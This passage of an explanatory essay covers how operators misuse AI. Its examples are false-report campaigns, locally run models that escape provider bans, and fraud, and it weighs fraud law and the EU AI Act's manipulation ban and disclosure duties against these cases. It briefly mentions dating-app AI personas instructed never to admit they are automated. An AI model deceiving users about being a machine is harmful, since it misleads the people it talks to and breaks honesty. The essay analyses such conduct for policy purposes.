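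People can also make false accusations on purpose. The Chinese law enforcement official whose activity OpenAI described claimed that his side had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. The official also suggested that some false reports used AI-generated screenshots as evidence. If companies acted quickly on each other's warnings, such operators could silence someone on many platforms at once.

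### Models outside any provider's view

Refusals, reviews and sharing all rely on a company that controls the service or can observe how people use it. If an operator runs a downloaded model on her own computers, there may be no such company. According to the official's status reports, the Chinese campaign used DeepSeek and Qwen models this way.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million mobile phone SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped Claude's part in the development. But the finished system runs its models on local machines, so the ban did not affect its operation.

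The finance director's tasks are much less demanding than building a national surveillance system. A modest local model could probably write her reports and letters, so a determined director would lose little if every large provider refused to serve her. The lenders, the clerk and the bank would still have the same chances to notice the scheme.

Governments could restrict the release of downloadable models, but many people use them for privacy or research, and restrictions would do little about copies already in circulation. Limiting what people do with these models' output is more practical.

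### Holding the operator liable

An operator can be legally liable whichever model she used, and even if she used none. In England and Wales, for example, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or expose someone else to a loss. The finance director knows her cash figure is false, and using a service to put it into a report does not make her less guilty.

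The European Union's AI Act adds rules specifically about AI, which take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on harmful manipulation and deception |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose AI and label some of its output |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duties for systems already on the market before August, and new bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
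| 2 December 2027 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system uses techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The aim or effect must be to distort people's behaviour, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

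The ban covers operators as well as developers. Its wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, includes "the use of an AI system" alongside selling one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone, so it can also cover careless operators. The shop owner whose adverts drifted into falsehood therefore couldn't rely on her good intentions alone. The harm condition would give her a better defence, since an exaggerated claim about pollen will usually cost a customer no more than the price of an air purifier.

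Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The finance director might fall outside it too, because her services use no deceptive technique of their own. Fraud law fits her case much better.

The disclosure rules have a wider scope than the ban and should be easier to enforce. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Operators, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and any AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control.

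These EU rules probably didn't apply to the dating network, because the studio was in China and its intended users were in the United States. A similar app operating in the EU would clearly conflict with them if its personas were also instructed never to admit that they were automated. An authority wouldn't need to prove that users were significantly harmed, only that the app hadn't told them that its personas were automated. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

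A French agency created the fake news network, which makes it easier for EU authorities to reach. But most of the network's known activity took place before the disclosure rules took effect, and the duty to label its articles would depend on whether anyone at the agency had reviewed them.

Disclosure also reveals less than people might expect. If the finance director's report were marked as AI-generated, the lenders would learn that she had used a common office tool, but nothing about the bank balance. A mark is much more useful to someone on a dating app, because the fact being hidden from them is that they are talking to a machine.

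The EU's high-risk AI rules will not add much for now. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates two bans to 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images, not deception in general.

Those bans do suggest how a law could divide responsibility between a provider and an operator. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to produce the forbidden material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. An operator breaks them only by using a system for that purpose, so accidental output doesn't count. The regulation adds that the bans do not prevent prosecution under ordinary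 criminal law.

A similar rule for deception would cover the finance director but not the shop owner, at least until she learned that her claim was false. Providers would have to take reasonable precautions but would not have to guarantee every customer's honesty. The rule would be harder to apply to deception, though. A filter can often recognise a sexual image, even if it can't tell whether the person consented, but nothing in a cash report shows that the number at the top is false.

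The EU's disclosure duties have applied only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how well the new rules deter anyone. Older laws against fraud have not stopped scam compounds in Cambodia. Governments can also exempt themselves. The AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. Liability is likely to work best on people like the finance director, who can be identified and whose salary and home are within a court's reach.

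Punishing every false statement made with AI, whether or not the operator knew about it, would also burden honest operators. A small shop might have to check each sentence or stop using AI for adverts. A narrower duty to hold evidence for factual claims would be less of a burden. Under that duty, the shop owner would have had to ask the manufacturer for the laboratory report in February, before she published her first advert, and would have learned then that it didn't exist.
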